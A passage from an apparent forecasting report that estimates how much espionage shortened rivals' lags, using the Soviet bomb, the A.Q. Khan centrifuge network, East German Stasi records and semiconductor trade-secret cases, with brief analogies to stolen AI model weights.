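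The Soviets also spent time checking what they had stolen. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and they did the work independently. Wellerstein thinks this makes the time saved very hard to quantify. Gordin questions whether the Soviets saved any time, though he accepts that they avoided a lot of uncertainty.

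A saving of zero is hard to believe, because checking a design that works is usually quicker than finding one. Kurchatov wrote that the intelligence let his programme bypass "many very labor-intensive phases". Haynes similarly points out that the Americans tried several methods of enriching uranium, some of which failed or cost too much, and that the Soviets could avoid the failures.

Haynes goes too far, however, in saying that the Soviets needed only a fraction of the American time and manpower. Stalin ordered an all-out effort in August 1945, after Hiroshima, and the Soviets tested a bomb four years later. The Americans had taken less than three years to go from plans on paper in late 1942 to a test in July 1945. Wellerstein has seen estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the Soviet bomb, at least as many as worked on the American one during the war. Without espionage, the Soviets,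 who were poorer and had worse ore, may well have needed even longer.

Some of the help was public. Within days of the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, hoped that one approved account would make clear what former staff could and could not discuss. The report described the scale of the effort and the ways of separating uranium, and Gordin found that the Soviets used it as a checklist of problems to solve and as a primer for thousands of new engineers. It had deliberate gaps, some of which the spies filled. Even without spies, the Soviets would have had the report and would have known from Hiroshima that a bomb could work, so an estimate of what espionage achieved should exclude any time saved by either.

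The evidence makes one to two years a reasonable estimate of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union, though the true figure could be considerably lower or higher. Even a year could matter. According to Haynes, one reason Stalin gave for approving North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 was that the Soviet Union now had the bomb.

### What American forecasters got wrong

American intelligence began forecasting the Soviet bomb almost three years before the test. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the forecasts of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates. The July 1948 forecast also appears in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, a memorandum from the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, to President Truman.

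| Date of forecast | When the first Soviet bomb would come |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 at the very earliest |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953; mid-1950 remotely possible |
| 24 August 1949 | The same |
| **29 August 1949** | **The Soviet Union tests its first bomb** |
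| 20 September 1949 | Most probably mid-1953 |

The last forecast came out three weeks after the test and three days before Truman announced it. An American weather plane had already picked up radioactive debris over the North Pacific, but the office that wrote the forecast had little contact with scientific intelligence. Hillenkoetter told Congress that the error was only "a few months", but the date he had called most probable was 46 months late, and even the date he had called remotely possible was about ten months late.

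If espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, it could account for a quarter to a half of those 46 months. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951, about 16 months after the actual date. The British had not discovered Fuchs either, so ignorance of the spies cannot explain why the American forecast was another two and a half years later. The 16-month British error fits the usual estimates of the time espionage saved, but this may be a coincidence, because the British forecast also rested mainly on the supply of uranium.

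Most of the American error seems to have come from underestimating the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Analysts relied on geological surveys from before the war and concluded that the supply was too small. From late 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 the plant was shipping 30 tons of calcium a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of such calcium a year. The analysts reasoned that known reserves could not support a programme of that size, and continued to trust the surveys. When the CIA accepted in July 1948 that the reserves were larger, it raised its estimate of how many bombs the Soviets could build but did not change its estimate of when they would have the first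 one.

The forecasters also based their timetable on the American project. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviets had at best reached the stage of a small pilot reactor, as the Americans had in December 1942. The Americans had then needed 31 months to test a bomb, and 31 months from June 1947 is January 1950. Steury notes that this method did not account for espionage, published information, German scientists or the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. Forecasting an AI follower's progress purely from what it can develop by itself is the same mistake.

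Discovering the spies earlier probably would not have corrected the forecast. The analysts had considered espionage in general terms and decided that the Soviets' lack of good ore cancelled out any benefit from it. They would have needed to know that the Soviets had both the implosion design and enough uranium to use it.

### What carries over to other technologies

The time saved by espionage is easier to apply to other fields as a proportion than as a number of years. The Soviet test came 49 months after the American test of July 1945. Without a saving of one to two years, the lag would have been 61 to 73 months, so espionage cut it by between a fifth and a third. In a field where the follower is only eight months behind, espionage can't save two years, but it could still cut the lag by a similar proportion.

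Even the proportion of time saved depends on how much work is left after the theft. A country with a perfect drawing of a bomb still has to build reactors and make plutonium, but someone who steals a finished program or the weights of an AI model can use them as soon as they have suitable machines. Stolen designs also go out of date at different speeds. The implosion design that Fuchs described in 1945 was just as useful in 1949, whereas a four-year-old AI training technique might be of little use.

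According to Wellerstein, generals such as Groves wanted secrecy to make the bomb more expensive for the Soviet Union to develop and to delay it. They did not need secrecy to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union for ever. This view applies to more than the bomb. On this view, a leak is a failure to the extent that it shortens the delay, and secrecy can succeed even if every rival eventually catches up.

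The rate at which people spied is much less likely to carry over to AI laboratories. Fuchs turned down $1,500 from his courier, and Hall went looking for a Soviet contact at 19. Both were communists, at a time when the Soviet Union was an American ally and many educated people admired it. Germany had no such following among the project's scientists, and historians know of no German agent inside the project. Money, nationalism and threats to relatives can also produce spies, but applying the Los Alamos rate to an AI laboratory assumes they produce as many as communism did in 1944.

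## Estimating from the A.Q. Khan network: who received centrifuge technology and what they made of it

The Soviet Union was a single, unusually able recipient, so its case shows little about how much the result of a theft depends on the recipient. Abdul Qadeer Khan's network allows a comparison. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in 1975, and by 2003 the technology had reached Pakistan, Iran, North Korea and Libya. Pakistan enriched uranium within two and a half years, while Libya spent about $100 million and never finished a plant.

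A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. This leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them in a chain called a cascade.

### From the Netherlands to Pakistan

In May 1972 Khan joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005) describes what followed. Within a week Khan was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo, without clearance but with his employers' consent. In September 1974, four months after India's first nuclear test, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister offering his services. Later that year he got the job of translating papers on two advanced German centrifuges and spent 16 days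 with them unsupervised. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started work, because he asked about matters outside his own projects. His firm moved him off enrichment two months before he left. American officials later twice talked the Dutch out of arresting him, because they wanted to keep monitoring him. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of stopping a theft separately from the chance of suspecting the thief.

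Pakistan gave Khan his own laboratory in July 1976, and it first enriched uranium on 4 April 1978, less than 28 months after he left the Netherlands. By the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Along with documents, Pakistan had received Khan himself, who had worked around the centrifuges for three years, and his list of suppliers, which let it buy parts that it could not yet make.

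The laboratory's first centrifuge, the P-1, followed one of the German designs, and its successor, the P-2, was about twice as productive. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, put the P-1's output at two to three separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year. A bomb that needs 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium takes about 3,000 units, so a country would need 1,000 to 1,500 P-1s, or about half as many P-2s, to make one such bomb a year.

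### Three customers

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. The change to the P-2 centrifuge also left him with unwanted P-1 parts. Western intelligence services apparently missed his move from importing to exporting because they believed he was working only on Pakistan's programme.

In the table below, the time hidden runs from the first known or suspected delivery until a government or the press exposed the programme.

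| Recipient | What arrived | Reported price | Time hidden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Two German designs and a list of suppliers, 1975 | None: Khan stole them | About 3 years | Enriched uranium in 1978, a bomb's worth by the mid-1980s |
| Iran | P-1 drawings and parts from 1987, P-2 parts around 1995 | $3 million for the 1994–95 shipments; total unknown | 15 years | A working cascade in 2006, later its own models |
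| North Korea | P-1 and P-2 designs, possibly used machines, from about 1997 | Missile technology in exchange | About 5 years | A large plant by 2010 |
| Libya | Some P-1 parts in 1991, 20 whole P-1s in 1997, two P-2s in 2000, many P-2 parts from 2002 | About $100 million | Nearly 13 years | No complete cascade |

Iran turned to the black market in the mid-1980s after failing to get nuclear fuel technology openly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later obtained a copy of a handwritten 1987 offer to supply a disassembled centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines (IAEA, 2006). Iran maintained that it received only drawings and some components of one or two centrifuges. The drawings were valuable because they showed the parts of the P-1 centrifuge in detail and came with specifications for making and assembling them (IAEA, 2005). Laufer reports that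 more than 2,000 components and sub-assemblies had followed by 1995.

Iran was slow to use all this. It says only three researchers worked on centrifuges between 1987 and 1993, according to *核不拡散ニュース No.0076*, a newsletter from Japan's atomic energy agency. The press revealed the plant at Natanz in August 2002. According to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges*, a cascade there first produced enriched uranium in April 2006, 19 years after the offer. It had 164 IR-1s, Iran's version of the P-1. Each IR-1 yields about 0.8 units a year, so a bomb a year would take some 3,750 of them, roughly three times as many as Braun and Chyba's figures imply for the P-1.

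But Iran went on to develop two newer centrifuge models of its own, the IR-2m and IR-4, using Khan's P-2 drawings and components. By November 2022 it was also running nearly 7,000 IR-1s. It had thousands of centrifuges when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025).

The evidence on North Korea is thinner. North Korea supplied Pakistan with the design of its Nodong missile, and Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998. Pakistan denied sending centrifuge technology in return until April 2004, when it released parts of a confession by Khan. Laufer thinks the shipments may have included discarded machines as well as drawings. North Korea tried to buy aluminium tubing for about 4,000 centrifuges from a German company, with papers naming a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the customer, but the authorities stopped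 the ship in Egypt in April 2003. But the programme continued, and in November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant at Yongbyon that its engineers said held 2,000 centrifuges. It is not known how much of that plant came from Khan.

### Why Libya's centrifuges stayed in their boxes

Khan first offered centrifuge technology to Libya in January 1984, and Libya declined because it thought it lacked the people and industry to use it. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008) reports that Libyan technicians were already trying to build a centrifuge with a foreign expert's help but had none that worked when the expert left in 1992. Libya bought P-1 drawings and parts from Khan in 1991 but thought them poor value. UN sanctions the next year left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai, and some of it ended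 up with Iranian scientists.

Libya tried again in 1995, and in 1997 it received 20 assembled P-1s and components for 200 more. It first tested a single machine successfully in October 2000. Technicians then began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had completed none by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security.

By then Libya had also ordered 5,000 P-2s, and it later raised the order to 10,000. Laufer estimates that an order of that size required about a million parts. On Braun and Chyba's figures, the finished plant could have produced enough uranium for 13 to 20 bombs a year. The parts started to arrive in large quantities in December 2002. A year later Libya renounced its weapons programme, and in January 2004 inspectors found the P-2 parts still in unopened boxes, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan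 Arab Jamahiriya* (2004) records.

The unopened boxes are weaker evidence of Libyan incompetence than they seem, because no rotors (the tubes that spin) had arrived, and nobody could have assembled a P-2 without them. Western governments also intercepted more components aboard a ship, the BBC China, in October 2003, although they missed one container, which reached Libya the following March. The 20 complete P-1s are better evidence, because Libya took longer to get one of these ready-made machines through a test than Pakistan took to go from drawings to enriched uranium.

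*Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) attributes Libya's failure to the weakness of its state. Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s to keep power for himself, which left nobody able to plan and check a complicated technical project. Scientists often stayed away from work, and the regime could hardly dismiss them because it had so few. Staff left some equipment packed because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it, and sand clogged the research reactor's cooling pipes.

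The sellers did little to make up for this. They arranged training for Libyan staff in skills such as welding and handling gas, but none in assembling or running a centrifuge. Libya also received documents on nuclear weapon design in late 2001 or early 2002, and told the IAEA that it had never assessed whether they were credible. This surprised the inspectors, given how much Libya was spending on enrichment.

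Spending is therefore a poor guide to how well a country can absorb the technology. Based on known payments, Libya spent the most and got the least. The Libyan official who turned Khan away in 1984 because the country lacked qualified people made a better forecast than anyone who judged the programme by its later purchases.

### Base rates from four cases

Three of the four recipients eventually had a working enrichment plant, a base rate of 75 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be very different. A forecaster who started by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely would conclude from these four cases that there is a 90 per cent chance the true rate lies between about 34 and 92 per cent.

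The rate also depends heavily on the deadline and on what counts as success. Only Pakistan is known to have enriched uranium within five years of its first delivery, a rate of one in four. Pakistan is also the only clear case of a country that got its first bomb material this way. By CIA estimates, North Korea had already extracted enough plutonium for at least two weapons before Khan's help began, and Iran is not known to have built a weapon. Forecasting whether a country will ever have working centrifuges therefore requires quite a different base rate from forecasting whether it will have a bomb within ten years.

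These four are only the known recipients. Laufer warns that the full extent of Khan's dealings is unknown and lists a suspected offer to Syria in the mid-1990s. One undiscovered recipient that failed would lower the success rate from 75 to 60 per cent, and one that succeeded would raise it to 80. A failure is probably easier to hide, because there is no large plant to find. We know about Libya's failure in such detail only because Libya confessed. If it had quietly scrapped the equipment, historians might now count three successes out of three. So 75 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of how often recipients eventually succeed.

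Some offers never led to a transfer. Iraq turned one down in 1990 because it suspected a trap, according to a memo that inspectors found five years later and could not authenticate. A forecaster who starts from the number of offers a thief might make has to allow for refusals as well as failures.

The programmes stayed hidden for nine years on average, which is probably an underestimate because it excludes any that are still secret. The Khan case can't be used to estimate a company's yearly risk of theft. Researchers study Urenco because its technology was stolen, and data on the four recipients can't be used to work out how many similar companies kept their secrets.

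### When a recipient becomes a supplier

Pakistan first received centrifuge technology and then supplied it to others, a pattern known as onward transfer. Braun and Chyba use the term "proliferation rings" for networks of developing countries that sell one another the nuclear and missile technology they have mastered and buy what they lack. Pakistan, for example, supplied centrifuges to North Korea and bought missiles from it. They argued that such trade would make weapons cheaper and quicker to acquire, and that if the rings grew unchecked, their members would eventually manufacture everything themselves and the industrial countries' export controls would no longer restrict them.

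Khan's network still depended heavily on outside firms in 2003. The IAEA traced the equipment for Libya to companies and middlemen in 13 countries, including Germany, Japan, Spain and Switzerland. A Malaysian factory made 25,000 aluminium components under a $13 million contract, and its managers said they had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai. This dependence gave the authorities chances to intervene, and they used two of them to intercept the tubing for North Korea and the cargo of the BBC China.

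Designs are harder to intercept than centrifuge tubes. Libya gave the IAEA two compact discs, one with a full set of P-1 drawings and instructions for assembly and testing, the other with similar material on the P-2. In its 2008 report, the IAEA worried that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, existed in electronic form and was therefore easy to pass on. Unlike someone who sells a centrifuge, someone who sells a copy of a disc still has the original, as would a thief who sold copies of an AI model's weights.

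Twelve years passed between Khan's theft and the offer to Iran. In that time, Pakistan had to master the technology and replace its first machines. A recipient that can resell an exact copy does not have to wait for either step.

Forecasters also go wrong if they treat each recipient as a separate risk. Iran, North Korea and Libya all depended on what A.Q. Khan carried out of the Netherlands in 1975. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone steals a design in the next decade, and that the thief's country would certainly pass it on to three others. The chance that all four countries get it is then 10 per cent, and so is the chance that at least one does. A forecaster who gives each country its own independent 10 per cent chance would put the chance that all four get it at 0.01 per cent, which is a thousand times too low, and the chance that at least one does at 34 per cent, which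 is more than three times too high.

### Whether they needed Khan

Many countries built centrifuges without a supplier like the Khan network. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries.

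His argument begins with how much easier enrichment has become. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, according to a passage from Kemp in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made one bomb's worth of uranium a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp puts its cost in 2014 at as little as $20 million, about a fifth of what Libya paid Khan's network.

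The knowledge was also available. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had developed centrifuges in the Soviet Union, patented his design in the West after 1957. The design has changed little since then, while most countries' industry has improved a great deal. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of Kemp's 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Kemp concludes that governments should put less effort into controlling technology and more into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

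In an interview with Kemp, MIT News' *3 Questions* names Italy and Sweden among the countries that developed the technology independently. Both are rich and industrialised, so their success is weak evidence about Libya or Syria. Kemp's claim about "nearly all states" therefore rests partly on his analysis of what the centrifuge requires. His claim about weapons also goes beyond his evidence, since most of these countries never made any and so did not show that they could.

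Braut-Hegghammer argues that dictators who hollow out their own institutions manage nuclear programmes badly, even with extensive foreign help. Kemp partly agrees, telling MIT News that running a research and development programme is still hard and that Libya and possibly Iraq failed at it. They differ mainly over how common such states are, and Kemp expects them to be a small subset. Iraq fits neither argument well. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait, despite its chaotic administration. But its progress before the invasion relied partly on equipment bought from Germany and other countries.

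The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly. Kemp does not dispute that controls cause delay. In Jenkins's summary, they force a state to develop the centrifuge on its own and spend time on the faults that follow. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) adds that Kemp considers controls useful for limiting the spread of high-performance centrifuges.

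If Kemp is broadly right, the network changed less than its customer list suggests. A state capable of building centrifuges would have got them anyway, somewhat later, and Libya could not use what it bought. Khan's help would have mattered most to states that could use the technology but not develop it. North Korea may not have been one of them, since Braun and Chyba note that it built its plutonium reactors from published information about a British design. A forecaster should credit a supplier with the whole capability only for states of this kind, and with just the time saved for states that could develop the technology themselves.

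Nobody has a good estimate of how much time Khan saved his customers. Iran still took 19 years, which makes a large saving hard to believe, although a programme with three researchers was not being treated as urgent. The improvement in the quality of Iran's centrifuges is clearer. Khan gave Iran the P-2, the kind of better machine that Kemp thinks controls can still keep from spreading, and Iran's newer models are derived from it.

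The network may also have made its customers easier to catch. Kemp argues that a small plant built at home is enormously difficult to detect, whereas North Korea's tubes and Libya's components had to travel by sea under false papers. Breaking up the network removed a shortcut, but any customer able to do the work itself could continue, with fewer foreign purchases for governments to trace.

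## Estimating from semiconductor and industrial espionage: how much of a gap theft closes

The Soviet and Khan cases involve very few recipients, and historians can only guess how each would have managed without stolen designs. The effect of theft is easier to measure for East Germany, because its intelligence service's log of what informants sent home survives. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, matched this log to the performance of East German industry. They estimate that without industrial espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. In several more recent semiconductor cases, stolen know-how helped a newcomer start production, but it did not bring any newcomer level with the leader.

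### What the East German log contains

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, stole technology largely because Western governments would not let the country buy it. By the end of 1988 its science and technology section had about 260 full-time staff. Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in a working paper also called *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, describe its informants as mostly salaried engineers and scientists, often in the middle ranks. One worked for the American chip company Texas Instruments.

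The log covers 189,725 items that arrived between 1970 and 1989. Each entry has a date, the informant's code name and a list of keywords. The economists used the keywords to assign each item to one or more industries. Computers and electronics attracted the most spying, according to BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*.

For each industry they also calculated total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They then ran a regression, which in simplified form is:

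change in log(West German productivity ÷ East German productivity) = *β* × earlier inflow of stolen information, relative to output + controls + error

The controls include research activity in both countries and the size of the gap at the start. A negative *β* means that East Germany caught up faster, or fell behind more slowly, in industries that received more stolen information. In the published results, as ITIF, an American think tank, summarises them, an inflow one standard deviation larger cut the gap by 7.3 percentage points. (A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, so this compares a heavily targeted industry with an ordinary one.)

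Spies might have concentrated on industries that East Germany was about to improve anyway, in which case *β* would include the effect of investment as well as spying. The 2017 working paper describes two ways around this. One counts only information from informants already active at the start of the period, before anyone could have chosen them to fit later plans. The other uses cases where an informant suddenly stopped reporting. The economists also checked whether East German spying predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and other developed countries. It did not, so a slowdown in the West German industries that the spies targeted is unlikely to explain the result.

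### How much of the gap the spies closed

The 13.3 per cent is a change in the ratio of East German to West German productivity, not the share of the gap that spying closed. If East German productivity was 40 per cent of the West German level with spying, it would have been 34.7 per cent (40 × 0.867) without it. Spying would then have closed 5.3 points of a 65.3-point gap, or about 8 per cent of it.

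The effect is larger when expressed as a lag. If West German productivity had always grown by 2 per cent a year, it would have passed the 40 per cent level 46 years earlier and the 34.7 per cent level 53 years earlier. Spying would therefore have cut the lag from 53 years to 46, or by 13 or 14 per cent, and that percentage is the same for any steady growth rate. Espionage cut the Soviet lag on the atomic bomb by more, between a fifth and a third on the usual estimates. The larger reduction is unsurprising because the bomb was a single project with priority for money and people, while the German figure is an average over whole industries.

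A small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, so the volume of stolen material is a poor guide to the damage, just as the number of spies was at Los Alamos. If spies try to take 100 documents, of which two matter, and security staff stop 90 at random, there is still a 19 per cent chance that at least one of the two gets out.

Industries that were already close to the West German level gained most, even though the most backward industries had the most to learn. An engineer who obtains a process for making a better component needs suitable machines, pure materials and colleagues who understand the process, and an industry near the frontier is more likely to have them. Pakistan and Libya differed in much the same way when they received centrifuge designs. The pattern may not hold for stolen AI weights, because a recipient needs less to use weights than to use know-how.

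### What the German study leaves open

The regression compares industries with one another, so it can't detect a benefit or cost that reached every industry equally. Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research. If their calculation removes the spying but holds research spending fixed, 13.3 per cent overstates the net gain, because without spies the country would probably have done more of its own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis judged the programme a failure because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs. The industry data make outright failure hard to believe, though she may well be right about the damage to East German science.

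The estimate of the overall effect also rose considerably between the working paper and the published article, so 13.3 per cent is less precise than it looks. East Germany had a planned economy under a trade embargo, with few other ways to get Western technology. A company that can hire foreign engineers, buy machines and read open research has more substitutes for a stolen document. BSE argues that today's centralised states, such as China and Russia, may turn stolen information into productivity in a similar way to East Germany, which is plausible, but the study has no data on either country.

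### Chip companies that received stolen know-how

A chip factory makes circuits by repeating hundreds of steps, in which machines deposit, pattern and etch very thin layers of material. The finished chip reveals the circuit but very little about the temperatures, gases and machine settings that produced it. What a thief takes therefore matters a great deal. (Someone who smuggles finished chips avoids the problem, because the buyer only has to run them.)

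| From and to | What the recipient got | Gap before and after | Time to detection | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel to the Soviet Union | Chips to copy | About 5 years for one processor, 7 for its successor | Years: a KGB defector in place revealed the wider programme in 1981 | No trial; France expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983 |
| TSMC to SMIC | Process know-how, through hired staff | About 2 years in the mid-2000s, 4 by 2015 | Under 4 years from SMIC's founding to the first lawsuit | Settlement in 2005; jury verdict for TSMC, then a second settlement, in 2009 |
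| Micron to UMC, for Fujian Jinhua | Files on memory design and production | No production before; plant stalled after | Under a year | UMC pleaded guilty in 2020; Jinhua settled with Micron in 2023 and won acquittal in 2024 |
| Samsung to CXMT | Allegedly a full production recipe | No production before; about 3.5 years behind in 2019 | About 7 years to the first arrests | Several individuals convicted; proceedings continued in 2026 |
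| SK Hynix to Chinese companies | Image-sensor secrets | Unknown | Unknown | One employee convicted |
| TSMC to Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary | Data on 2-nanometre production | No rival chipmaker known to have received it | 23 months | Engineers convicted and the subsidiary fined in 2026 |

The Soviet Union had a policy of copying Western chips, which gave it processors that ran Western software, but its lag behind Intel grew from about five years to seven. Intel launched its 8080 processor in 1974, and a Soviet clone was in use in a computer by 1979. Intel launched the 8086 in 1978, and Soviet engineers finished their clone in 1985, the year Intel released a processor two generations newer. The engineers could photograph a circuit layer by layer under a microscope, but they still had to work out how to mass-produce it.

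SMIC, a Chinese company that makes chips to other companies' designs, opened in 2000 and hired more than a hundred people from Taiwan's TSMC, the leader in that business. TSMC sued in 2003, accusing SMIC of obtaining trade secrets through these hires, and SMIC agreed in 2005 to pay $175 million. TSMC sued again the next year, won a jury verdict in 2009 and settled for another $200 million and a stake in SMIC. These were civil cases, so a count of criminal convictions would not include them.

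SMIC began 90-nanometre production roughly two years after TSMC. It was about four years behind at the newer 28-nanometre generation, which it reached in 2015, and again at the next major generation, which it reached in 2019. Whatever SMIC took around 2002 may have helped it start close behind the leader, but SMIC couldn't keep pace as each generation required new know-how and more complex machines. Later American export controls made those machines harder to get.

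In the Micron case, one theft led to a conviction, an acquittal and a settlement. Fujian Jinhua, a new, state-backed Chinese company, wanted to make DRAM, the main working memory in computers. It paid UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop the technology. UMC hired engineers from the Taiwanese subsidiary of Micron, an American memory company, and some brought Micron's files with them. Taiwanese investigators raided UMC in February 2017, within a year of one engineer's move. UMC pleaded guilty in the United States to trade-secret theft and paid a $60 million fine. A judge acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved their case against it.

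By then the verdict hardly mattered to the memory market. In October 2018 the US government had barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. The engineers installing its American equipment left, and the plant stalled before it reached volume production. Jinhua's failure is weak evidence about the value of Micron's secrets, because nobody saw what the company could have done with both the files and the machines.

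### Samsung's recipe and CXMT

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), another Chinese DRAM maker, got much further. South Korean prosecutors believe it obtained the recipe for Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM, which Samsung had spent five years and about 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing. The recipe gives the equipment and settings for each of some 600 steps, according to *HBM 잘나가자 삼성·SK하이닉스에 특허공세…美 소송부터 中 기술유출까지* (권, 2026). In August 2026 a former Samsung researcher who had helped found CXMT testified that CXMT's top executives had set out to take the recipe.

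Prosecutors also describe a written plan called Project Hefei. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* reports that the plan was to obtain the recipe by September 2016, hire key Samsung engineers by October, finish development in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers (discs of silicon that hold many chips) a month by August 2018. CXMT reportedly first tried to work from collective memory. If so, its interest in the written recipe suggests that memory was not enough for a process with 600 steps. These are the prosecution's claims, and the courts have not yet ruled on all of them.

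The convictions so far are of individuals. A Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager named Kim to seven years in prison (DIGITIMES, *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT*). An appeal court cut this to six in July 2025 because Kim had cooperated (Financial News, *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced*, 2025). A former Samsung researcher received seven years in April 2026. He was one of ten people prosecutors indicted in 2025, and the authorities said the leak had helped prepare the way for China to develop high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need (Reuters, *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*, 2026).

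채 (2026), in *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, reports that Kim, a convicted former manager, told an appeal court in September 2026 that the process CXMT used was Samsung's. This is strong evidence because Kim was in a position to know. But a defendant who wants a shorter sentence has a reason to tell the court what it wants to hear, and cooperating had already taken a year off Kim's sentence.

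Samsung began making its 18-nanometre memory in February 2016. CXMT announced production of a comparable generation in September 2019, 43 months later and 39 months after it was founded. If CXMT would otherwise have needed five years, as Samsung did, it would have started production in mid-2021, about 64 months behind Samsung. On that assumption, the stolen recipe cut the lag by roughly a third, which is at the top of the range for the Soviet bomb.

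The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A new company without Samsung's experience might have needed more than five years. But CXMT also had experienced engineers, machines it could buy and, by its own account, technical documents from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker. Each may have saved some of the time attributed to theft.

SK Hynix, Samsung's main Korean competitor, has also lost secrets to Chinese companies. In its best documented recent case, the Seoul High Court upheld the sentence of an employee who passed on image-sensor technology while looking for a new job, including at Huawei's chip unit (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*). Because the technology was for image sensors, the case is not evidence of China's progress in memory.

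### The TSMC 2-nanometre case

The engineer Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells TSMC its production machines. From August 2023 he persuaded former colleagues to open confidential files on their work laptops, and he photographed the screens with his phone. Another engineer used an unsuspecting colleague's password to reach files he had no permission to open. 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) describes both methods. TSMC noticed irregularities and went to the authorities on 8 July 2025, 23 months after the theft began.

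Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron sell more etching machines to TSMC, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). The court sentenced him to ten years and three other TSMC engineers to between two and six years, and fined Tokyo Electron's subsidiary NT$150 million (nearly $5 million). Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the last two engineers' appeals in July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the technology reached anyone else. The case helps estimate how easily staff can take secrets out of a well-guarded company, but it is not a reason to lower estimates of how far Chinese chipmakers trail TSMC.

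In a newer case, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees in July 2026 over technology allegedly meant for China. It was Taiwan's first China-linked prosecution to involve "national core technologies" (Chen (2026), *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). One of the four, a former deputy manager, allegedly copied 21 confidential documents. Investigators found the case while looking into a suspected spy network with links to the Chinese military, according to James (2026), *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*. No court has yet reached a verdict.

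### Theft can also slow the leader

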